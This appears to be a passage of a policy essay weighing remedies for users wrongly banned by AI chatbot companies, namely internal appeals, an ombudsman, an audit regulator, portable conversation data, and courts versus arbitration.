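Internal appeals work well when a company has overlooked something and its staff are willing to admit it, but badly when the user disputes the rule itself or reviewers trust the same faulty signal as the classifier. An ombudsman is more useful in those cases, and the prospect of outside review may also lead reviewers to handle internal appeals more carefully. Companies could reopen old appeals whenever they discover a fault, without waiting for a new institution.

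A regulator with audit powers would reduce the total number of wrongful bans more than an ombudsman would. It could demand random samples from every company, including those that refused to join a voluntary scheme, and fine any company that ignored the results. A government that could afford only one new office and cared mainly about accuracy should choose the regulator. But a regulator might never look at a particular user's complaint. It may also favour strictness, because after a mass shooting politicians will ask why a company left an account open, and few will ask about the people it banned by mistake. Its audits would therefore have to count both wrongful bans and accounts wrongly left open.

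For some users, the simplest solution is to make a ban matter less. If companies had to return a user's conversations within days, in a form a competing chatbot could read, many people could switch to a competitor without having to prove that they had done nothing wrong. This costs little and works even if the company refuses to reconsider. It would help much less if a developer has built a business on one model, or if a company has wrongly reported someone to the authorities.

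Courts are better when the loss is large or the law is unclear. A developer who has lost £200,000 may need more compensation than an ombudsman can award, and can justify the cost of a lawyer. A court could also settle whether the Digital Services Act covers a ban over private conversations with a chatbot. If one user won that argument, everyone else in the EU could gain access to the dispute bodies. Arbitration, which OpenAI's dispute process offers, is less likely to have that effect, because arbitrators usually decide in private and their rulings don't bind anyone in later cases.
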